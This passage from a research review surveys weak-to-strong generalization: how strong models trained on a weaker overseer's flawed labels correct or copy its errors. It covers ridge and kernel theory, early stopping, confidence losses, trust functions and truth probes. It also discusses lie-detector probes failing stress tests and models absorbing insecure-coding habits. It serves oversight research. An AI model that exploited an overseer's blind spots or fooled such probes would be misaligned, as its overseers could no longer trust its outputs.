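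A ridge penalty can also control how much the student learns. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* gives conditions under which the penalty makes the student's risk fall faster than the supervisor's as the number of true labels grows. The following example uses the paper's assumptions and ignores constant factors.

1. The eigenvalues fall as 1/k², and the target's power in eigenfunction k falls as 1/k³. A model that fits the first K eigenfunctions from n noisy labels misses about 1/K² of the target and adds noise of about K/n.
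2. With a million true labels, the best supervisor fits about 100 eigenfunctions and has a risk of about 0.0001.
3. A supervisor with too small a ridge might fit 63,000 eigenfunctions, which gives it a risk of about 0.06.
4. A student that fits only 100 eigenfunctions from the second supervisor's labels brings the risk back down to about 0.0001, provided that it has enough labels and features.

Wu and colleagues prove that the student's risk can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's only if the student fits fewer eigenfunctions. The student can always achieve a faster rate if the supervisor's error is mostly noise, and sometimes can if the error comes mostly from the part of the target the supervisor missed. If the supervisor already has the best possible settings, a student trained only on the supervisor's labels cannot improve the rate.

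Limiting the number of labels can by itself keep a student from fully copying its supervisor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) consider a student that has the same p features as its supervisor and trains to completion on m inputs without a ridge penalty. The student reproduces the supervisor exactly when m is at least p, but with fewer labels it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs.

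This selection favors directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same share, m/p, of the truth and of the error, and never does better than its supervisor. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of k, the student can improve on its supervisor with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it can do worse because it loses too much of the truth. In some cases, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of labels exceeds a fixed fraction of p. The three-group example had the same pattern, with the lowest student risk at 100 labels.

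When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more random features than its supervisor, the scarcer of the student's labels and features filtered the supervisor's errors. Adding too many labels eliminates the student's advantage if labels are scarcer, but adding labels is safe if features are scarcer, because it only reduces sampling error. They point to similar evidence from trained language models, where Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that too many supervisor-labeled examples drove the student's advantage toward zero.

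### Overfitting to the supervisor

Language models showed this pattern in the earliest weak-to-strong experiments, where Burns and colleagues (2023) tracked students' accuracy on the true labels during training. On chat preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. The decline probably came from learning errors that generalize to new inputs. It could not have come from memorizing repeated examples, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. When the student and supervisor were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

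To measure how much students lose by training to the end, Burns and colleagues stopped each one when its accuracy on the true labels was highest. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on preference data and 15 on language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to overstate a student's real accuracy.

Developers cannot use this method on tasks without true labels. They can instead stop training when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out examples, but on the language tasks this left PGR about 10 points below the level reached with true labels. The held-out labels contain the same error pattern as the training labels, so a student that learns the errors scores better on this test. The students copied some of the errors, since their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than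 the supervisors' accuracy.

The spectral account predicts this rise and fall in accuracy when f* lies mostly in faster eigenfunctions than e does. The result is not direct evidence for that account, because Burns and colleagues did not measure the eigenfunctions, and their fine-tuning could also have changed the features.

When label errors have no pattern, longer training does not always hurt. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, plus 1,400 randomly labeled cars. Smaller or shallower networks, and models with fixed features, eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars' labels. Larger, deeper networks performed best after they had fitted every random label, so early stopping gave no visible benefit. The result was similar when randomly labeled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

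For a simplified family of kernels, the need for early stopping can be derived from the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the shared rule and the part that memorizes individual examples. Some kernels need early stopping, while others keep improving until they fit every label. At the boundary between these two groups, full training gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

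Long training is still risky with a biased supervisor. A student network can memorize a random label on one image of a car without changing its answers about other images. But if an overseer consistently marks confident false claims as true, each such label pushes the student toward the same mistake on new claims.

### Relying on the student's own predictions

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce imitation by changing the training objective. Their confidence loss replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

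training target = (1 − α)g(x) + αs(x)

Here s(x) is the student's current answer, which is 1 if its predicted probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the overseer labels a confident false claim 1, but the student gives it only a 0.3 probability of being true. A threshold of one half rounds the student's prediction to 0, so with α at 0.75 the training target is 0.25. Training then makes the student slightly more certain that the claim is false, whereas ordinary training would push it toward 1. Whenever α exceeds one half, the student's rounded prediction has more weight than the label. If the student learns f* faster than e, many of its predictions will already be right by the time α is large, and the new objective can keep the student from later replacing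 them with errors.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with it also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

When the two models differed greatly in size, using true labels instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. In a few cases, the student matched the true answers more closely than the labels it had trained on. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, on datasets where larger models performed worse even with true labels.

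The confidence loss preserves the student's wrong answers in the same way. Suppose the student absorbed a common misconception during pretraining and gives a false claim a probability of 0.8, while the overseer correctly labels it 0. With α at 0.75, the training target is 0.75, so the correct label barely changes the student's answer. If the overseer's error is easy to learn, the student picks it up early, while α is still small, and the loss then reinforces it.

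The method also needs an estimate of how often the answer should be "true". Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the examples in each batch counted as true, which suited their balanced datasets. For other datasets, they recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions. The overseer in the confident-tone case marks 60% of claims as true when only 50% are, so a threshold based on this estimate would include that error.

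Developers can instead discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, which helped when the supervisor was about 60% accurate but not at 70% to 80%. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, argue that confidence measures often assign high trust to confident errors. They use a related dataset with true labels to train a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct. They then apply this trust function to the new task and train the student only on the labels it scores highest.

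The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisors were 43.1% accurate for the OLMo2 student and 52.6% for the Qwen3 student.

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Supervisor's, most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Supervisor's, most trusted | 80.9% | 87.1% |
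| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

In five of eight such pairs of models, the trust function's results were statistically indistinguishable from those with true labels, and in one they were better. The benefit was smaller in mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter student reached 26.6% with trusted labels, 26.0% with randomly chosen ones and 27.4% with true labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trust functions transfer well between datasets with the same format but poorly between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method also uses the supervisor's activations, which are unavailable when the supervisor is a person.

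Even if a filter removed every confident false claim that the overseer had mislabeled, the student's answers to new confident false claims would still depend on its inductive bias.

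## Experiments on errors that are easy or hard to copy

The linear theory predicts that equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing which labels were wrong while holding the error rate fixed. PGR had already depended heavily on the task in their main experiments.

### Results by task

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table gives PGR for students trained on the supervisor's labels in the ordinary way.

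| Task | PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| Chat preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

The language tasks were yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar topics. In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best first move. In the chat preference task, it had to predict which of two replies a person liked better, as a reward model does in chatbot training.

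Students learned chess puzzles well from supervisors of nearly their own size and poorly from much smaller ones. Burns and colleagues therefore used a chain of models, each labeling puzzles for the next larger one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of leveling off. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chat preferences.

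A different change raised PGR on chat preferences by 10 to 20 percentage points. Before training on the supervisor's labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, including the replies people had ranked worst, without seeing any rankings. Burns and colleagues had expected this step to make the task more prominent in the student's representation. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have given the student information about good replies.

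Better methods can raise PGR on these tasks. At the start of Wen and colleagues' 2026 study with AI agents, most earlier methods reached only about 0.2 on chat preferences, mathematics and coding. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached 0.97 on chat preferences, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

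### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although all of them trained on the same labels without early stopping. The reverse might have been expected, since a larger network can represent more functions and so could copy its supervisor more exactly. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

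On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so lower agreement with the supervisor's mistakes is the same as higher accuracy on those examples. The lower agreement in this result could arise because the errors are hard to learn or because the correct answers are easier for larger models. A chess puzzle has many wrong moves, so a student can disagree with a supervisor's wrong move and still be wrong. In chess, larger students again agreed less with their supervisors overall, but with the smallest supervisors they were hardly more accurate than smaller students.

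### Equal error rates, different errors

To control how easily a student could copy its supervisor, Burns and colleagues trained both as linear heads on frozen features. The features came from a mid-sized model's representation of SciQ, a collection of science questions with proposed answers. They trained each supervisor on only the first k features of 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then used it to label another 13,000. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor by giving the remaining features zero weight.

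1. **Errors the student can reproduce.** Trained on these labels, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on new examples much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the errors.
2. **Random errors.** The researchers started from the correct labels and flipped randomly chosen ones until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
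3. **A mixture.** They took the labels of the supervisor with 300 features and flipped some at random. The student returned to roughly the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips.

In the third case, the student averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the linear account predicts.

A second test used six sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the same error rate. One set came from a small model, as in the main experiments. For the others, Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped those of:

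- randomly chosen examples
- the longest prompts, measured in characters
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely across the six sets. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a small model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

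A one-feature example shows how the location of errors can matter this much. Suppose the feature z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is "true" whenever z is positive. A strong model is most confident where z is far from zero. The supervisor mislabels 30% of examples, and the student is a linear head fitted to plentiful data with labels of +1 and −1.

| Labels the supervisor gets wrong | Weight the student learns | Student's accuracy |
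|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% |
| The 30% nearest zero | 0.68 | 100% |
| A random 30% | 0.32 | 100% |
| The 30% farthest from zero | −0.13 | 0% |

Labels on examples far from zero have the most influence on the weight. Once the supervisor mislabels roughly the most extreme 24% of examples, the wrong labels outweigh all the correct ones, and the student learns the reverse of the truth. The effect would be weaker in a real student, which has many features, but the error rate alone does not determine the outcome.

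The errors on long prompts are harder for a linear head to fit. If 30% of prompts are long and length is unrelated to the answer, a head with one feature for truth and another for length learns a weight of 0.4 on truth and none on length, so it classifies every example correctly. To copy the errors, the student needs a feature for the combination of truth and length. The quick overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed suggests that fine-tuned language models already have such features or build them easily.

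Burns and colleagues also made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion of whether the answer was correct and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which usually reduces copying, PGR was 0.046 instead of about 0.8.

Later work confirms that language models tolerate a lot of random error. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models to judge whether reviews were positive after flipping some labels at random. Llama-2-7B reached 94.1% accuracy with correct labels, 95.1% with 30% of them flipped and 85.1% with 40% flipped. The much smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94.4% to 81.6% and 57.7% at the same error rates. The paper also cites evidence that BERT, an older language model, resists artificial random errors but does much worse with realistic errors that depend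 on the input.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined the internal computations of models that had memorized random wrong answers to problems such as four-digit addition. The models still computed the correct intermediate results while producing the memorized answers, and interfering with that computation also damaged the memorization. The memorization built on the general method rather than replacing it, which helps explain why it did little harm on other problems.

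### Errors that contradict nearby labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how errors get corrected using neighbors chosen for each input, such as its paraphrases or inputs with similar representations, rather than eigenfunctions. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbors the same answer. If a mislabeled input has correctly labeled neighbors, a robust student cannot fit the wrong label without also getting those neighbors wrong.

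The argument works only if mislabeled inputs are well connected to correctly labeled ones. Among the inputs with one particular true answer, let α be the share that the supervisor mislabels. These inputs have expansion c if, for every sufficiently large group of correctly labeled inputs, the fraction of mislabeled inputs with a neighbor in the group is more than c times the fraction of correctly labeled inputs in the group.

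For example, let α be 0.2 and c be 0.8, and suppose the student is robust and right on 95% of the correctly labeled inputs. At least 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, of the mislabeled inputs have a neighbor that the student gets right, and the student gives them the same correct answer. Its total error is therefore at most 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8.8%, compared with the supervisor's 20%.

A developer cannot observe how often the student is right, so Lang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of disagreement with the supervisor. If the student is robust everywhere and does not disagree with the labels too often,

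student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without any assumption about neighbors, the last term would be α. Extra terms cover students that are not robust at every input. Another version requires only that the student give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear head on a pretrained sentence representation. To estimate expansion, they generated paraphrases with language models. The student's error in the table is the worst of five training runs, and the limit comes from a tighter version of the theorem.

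| Reviews the supervisor labeled | Supervisor's error | Estimated expansion | Theoretical limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but made no net corrections on positive ones. This fits the theory, but the evidence is only one task with two groups, and the expansion estimates come from a heuristic search that may miss the worst case. Lang and colleagues point out that the result depends on the student's representation. A student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly.

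### How the neighborhood and spectral accounts fit together

The two accounts largely agree about which errors are easy to copy. Suppose that every input is equally common and has the same number of neighbors. Consider the operation that replaces a function's value at each input with its average over the neighbors. Eigenfunctions of this operation with eigenvalues near 1 hardly change from one neighbor to the next. If the error pattern e has coefficients v_i on eigenfunctions with eigenvalues μ_i, its average eigenvalue, weighted by power, is

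Σ_i μ_i v_i² / Σ_i v_i² = s − o

Here s is the chance that a random neighbor of a mislabeled input has the same error, and o is the chance that it has the opposite error. For the true answers, coded as +1 and −1, the corresponding average is 1 − 2d, where d is the share of neighboring pairs whose answers differ.

Isolated errors therefore lie mostly in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which a student with a similar kernel learns slowly. Errors that fill a whole neighborhood lie in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and have no correctly labeled neighbors to counteract them. Lang and colleagues note that contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to give related inputs similar representations, also depends on the spectrum of the network of neighbors.

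For the overseer who marks confident false claims as true, the result depends on which paraphrases count as neighbors. If paraphrases keep both the truth and the tone of a claim, every neighbor of a mislabeled claim has the same error, so the average eigenvalue of e is 1 and nothing leads the student to correct the error. If half of the paraphrases are confident and half are plain, whatever the original tone, averaging removes the half of the error's power that depends on tone. This lowers the average eigenvalue of e to 0.5, while the truth's average eigenvalue stays at 1.

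Kernel theory predicts the student's average error for a given number of labels or training time, but only for a student that learns linearly from its labels. The neighborhood theorem applies to any sufficiently robust classifier, including a fine-tuned network, but it gives only an upper limit and does not describe how copying increases with longer training. It also relies on the student failing to fit the errors, so it does not explain the benign overfitting that Xue and colleagues describe.

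*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends the neighborhood account by examining which training examples make correction possible. It focuses on overlap points, which contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The supervisor labels these points well, and the student can learn the harder pattern from them and apply it to other examples.

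The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method with a PGR of 0.75. The method scores each example partly by whether nearby examples in the student's representation have the same label, then trains on the top-scoring half. This should remove isolated errors, but it could keep a consistent bias, because confident false claims that lie close together and share the same wrong label would raise one another's scores.

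### When supervisor and student share errors

A student can also have the supervisor's errors before training starts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

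Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, distinguishes different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained the pairs on 15 of the original study's language tasks, using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between student and supervisor, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for these. Similarity then accounts for about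 12% of the remaining variation in gains. The experiment does not establish that similarity causes smaller gains, because it did not vary a model's errors while holding its abilities fixed.

Goel and colleagues also compared each student with a copy trained on true labels. When the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of those supervisor errors. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge that the student gained from its supervisor. Some may instead come from ordinary variation between training runs, since two copies of a model often differ on borderline questions.

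The usual ceiling for a student is the accuracy of a copy trained on true labels. This ceiling is too low if weak supervisors contribute knowledge of their own. Averaged over all runs, supervisors reached 79.2% accuracy, students 82.5% and the copies 86.3%. A student that correctly answered every example that either its supervisor or the copy got right would have reached 89.2%.

Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Because the compared models had similar ability, the results do not directly measure the overlap between a weak supervisor and a much stronger student. They are more of a concern for developers who use one advanced model to check another.

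### Shortcuts and human misconceptions

Small supervisors make whatever mistakes their training leaves them with. Several later experiments chose the errors deliberately or collected them from people.

Systematic errors often come from a shortcut that usually works. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them, and then fail on the minority photographed on land. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed supervisors trained on such unbalanced data. With enough labels, the student always improves on its supervisor if the minority makes up the same share of both models' training inputs. As the two shares diverge, the gain shrinks and can disappear. They found the same pattern in experiments on several benchmarks. The student often did better after a second round of training on only the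 examples it was most confident about.

Mathematics teachers have long documented errors that students make consistently, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns b(cx + d) into bcx + d. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated algebra solutions containing 20 such misconceptions and fine-tuned three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on these solutions. They counted a misconception as learned if the model reproduced it on at least 90% of the problems where it applied.

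The models learned the misconceptions when the training data included the intermediate steps, but not when it contained only the wrong final answers, however many examples it contained. A model trained on one misconception applied it too widely and got other problems wrong, unless correct solutions made up about a quarter of its training data. Models trained on ten misconceptions at once learned them without losing their ability to solve problems correctly, but 5 to 80 examples of each were too few.

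The result matters because supervisors often provide only a verdict. An overseer's faulty reasoning may be hard to learn from final answers and much easier to learn from written explanations. But a student that copied an error half the time would fall below the strict 90% threshold and still be unreliable.

Prompting experiments also suggest that models have difficulty imitating people's mistakes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict students' answers to mathematics problems. The model succeeded about 41% of the time and was considerably better at solving the problems correctly. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing a student with a misconception tended to drop the misconception at any sign of correction and work out the answer from their own knowledge. Neither result measures what a model would learn from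 thousands of labels containing the same mistake.

*HumanDec* (2026) tuned models to name the object in an image, using either people's real answers, including their mistakes, or the correct labels. When people had misidentified a blurred or noisy image, the models trained on human answers were better at predicting the specific mistake. There was no clear difference for sketches. But on a separate image collection, the models trained on correct labels predicted people's overall choices better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. Training on human answers taught the models some human errors but did not make them better at predicting people's answers in general.

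### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues raise the main objection to their own experiments, which is that pretrained models may copy human errors more readily than those of a small model. They expect that if two students know a task equally well, the one that better predicts its supervisor will benefit less from ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. The tendency of larger students to copy fewer errors could therefore reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are better at predicting people.

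Their controlled tests support part of this argument. Students copied errors that their features could easily express, and they almost completely imitated a supervisor whose opinion appeared in the prompt. The tests do not show that human errors are this easy to copy. When the supervisor's opinion is in the prompt, the student does not have to predict it, so imitation is easier than it would be in any realistic case.

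Pretraining could also make human errors easier to copy by teaching a model to recognize the circumstances in which people make them. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on code that includes some low-quality examples with security flaws. The model might learn to write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles low-quality code, using features it would already have for distinguishing careless work from careful work.

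The chat preference results don't settle whether pretrained representations favor the intended target or the supervisor's error pattern, although PGR was lowest there. The "true" labels for that task are people's choices, so a student that learned people's biases would score higher than one that ignored them.

Burns and colleagues used image models pretrained without labels to test whether students succeed only because they saw correct answers in pretraining. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. When trained on AlexNet's labels, linear heads on two pretrained models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. So students can outperform their supervisors without having seen correct answers in pretraining, but the supervisor was again a model, not a person.

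Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison directly by having people with third-grade knowledge supervise strong models. The kind of error these people make would matter. To copy a mistake in algebra, a student has to work out a faulty procedure, and the fine-tuned models failed to do that from final answers alone. Copying an overseer's weakness for confident wording is simpler, because the student only has to detect tone and combine it with truth. The errors on long prompts have the same form, and students learned those quickly.

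## What pretraining makes easy: truth, plausibility and human bias

A student can favor correct answers over its supervisor's errors only if pretraining has made truth easy to learn. Pretraining does not obviously do this, because a language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, and nobody labels that text as true or false. The text also contains many human errors, which pretraining might make just as easy to learn.

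Pretraining creates a feature that separates many true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed statements about animals. The probability that the probes ranked a random true statement above a random false one was 1.0 with pretrained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance.

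### How predicting text could produce a truth feature

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next one better.

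They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked which events happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.04% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because an article can correctly report that an event did not happen.

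Their toy model shows how the clustering could produce a truth feature. Each training example is a sequence x, y, x′, y′, where x and x′ are subjects such as "the capital of France" and y and y′ are attributes such as "Paris". With probability p, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair whether the example is truthful saves an average of

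H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits when it predicts y′. The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are truthful and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A transformer with a single layer can detect truthfulness as follows.

1. It memorizes which attribute belongs to each subject. When it reads x, it adds a vector for the attribute it expects and subtracts a vector for x. When it reads y, it adds a vector for the subject that y belongs to and subtracts a vector for y.
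2. If the pair is true, these four vectors cancel. If it is false, they remain and make the total longer.
3. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, rescales the total to a fixed length. This shrinks everything else in the longer vector, including a component that is the same for every example.

If all the weights equal 1, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length then shrinks a constant component of 1 to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one, and a linear probe can detect the difference. The greater shrinkage after a false pair also lowers the model's prediction loss by making it less confident about y′.

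When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model with 99% truthful examples, it memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth feature appeared only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly. With 99.9% truthful examples the feature appeared even later. With only truthful examples it never appeared, because the model had no falsehoods to detect and so gained nothing from being able to detect them.

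Results from Llama 3 8B fit the hypothesis. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks, and the probability of the correct word was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Shifting the activations in one layer from the "false" average toward the "true" average tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, so this direction affects the model's predictions.

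The evidence for the toy model's mechanism is weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published pretraining checkpoints, factual recall rose from 55% at step 10,000 to 87.5% at the end, while a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from 0.67 to 0.83. Recall and probe performance rose together instead of in separate phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalization created the feature.

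In the toy model, the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The false attributes are random, so no particular falsehood becomes common, but people repeat the same misconceptions. If most training examples gave the same wrong attribute for a subject, the model would memorize it and classify the real answer as false.

### Truth, familiarity and belief

TruthfulQA, a 2022 test with 817 questions, targeted common misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) recounts that the false answers appear frequently in training data and that the larger models of that time tended to be less truthful on the test. That result is dated, but the underlying problem remains, because what people often write matches the truth on most claims but not all.

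Truth also correlates with other things a model represents. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that reverse these correlations:

- A scoring rule in the prompt rewards false answers, which makes them more likely than true ones.
- The model plays a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction that the wrong answer follows.

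All eight linear probes from earlier work failed at least one of three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included correct answers in the wrong format. The models' activations therefore contain a direction for truth that is distinct from likelihood, a character's beliefs and compliance. But a probe may learn a different direction if truth coincides with these in its training data, and a student trained on an overseer's labels can go wrong in the same way.

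The choice of training statements can greatly affect how well a truth probe transfers to other statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording scored 0.49. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. A score of 0.07 is far below chance, so the smaller model's probe had learned something that reverses when the comparison does. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites work in which truth probes transferred between similar tasks but not between different kinds of task, which suggests that models have several notions of truth.

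Outdated beliefs resemble an overseer's errors more closely. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and tested them on claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the score of these outdated claims by only 0.05. A model can thus learn to speak for someone with false beliefs while its representation of truth hardly changes, so a student could still learn either to report the truth or to reproduce its supervisor's errors.

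However, the old beliefs did not start at the false end. They scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 before it, while statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86. The subject matter may explain some of this, since a claim about the ether is harder to judge than one about which city is in which country. Still, a linear head that relied on this direction would separate false but once-respectable claims from true ones less clearly than it separates obvious falsehoods from true claims.

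Probes also have more trouble detecting truth in unfamiliar text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation. They trained new probes on the altered versions, so a poor score reflects the model's representation and not just a probe's failure to transfer. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and declined as the text became less like what the model would expect to read. Scores fell in all four model families, and even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Overseers most need help with unfamiliar material, such as a large new program, where the truth feature may be weakest.

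### How much pretraining a student needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* models how a useful pretrained direction helps a student overcome a biased supervisor. The inputs are random vectors in d dimensions that vary most along a direction v. The correct answer is s(v*·x), where v* is the target direction and s is a fixed nonlinear function. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabeled data, stands in for pretraining. The student starts from the direction PCA finds and then trains on the supervisor's labels. The alignment coefficient

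ρ = |v·v*|

is 1 if the main direction in the data is the target and 0 if the two are unrelated.

The function s has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts from a random direction gets almost no indication of which way to move. The student's overlap with the target starts at about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Training on a number of labels proportional to d does not noticeably increase this overlap, even if every label is correct.

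The situation changes if the student starts near the target. Let w be the student's direction, D its distance from v*, and L its average loss on the supervisor's labels. Within a region around the target, called a basin,

∇L(w)·(w − v*) ≥ μD² − φD

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the target, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can change the gradient. The pull is stronger than the effect of the errors whenever the student's distance from the target, D, is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, training moves the student to within about 0.2 of the target, where the errors can cancel the pull. For three example functions, the proof guarantees a basin that extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees on each side of the target, but simulations suggest it can extend to about 50 degrees.

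The result guarantees that the student ends up closer to the target than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the basin. The supervisor's own direction fits its labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. Substituting zero into the inequality shows that any supervisor inside the basin is also within φ/μ of the target.

The direction that pretraining aligns the student with also matters. If the main direction in the data were the supervisor's instead of v*, the student would start with a rule that fits every label, so its gradient would be zero and it would copy every error. Assuming a high ρ rules this out, but ρ is uncertain for a real model.

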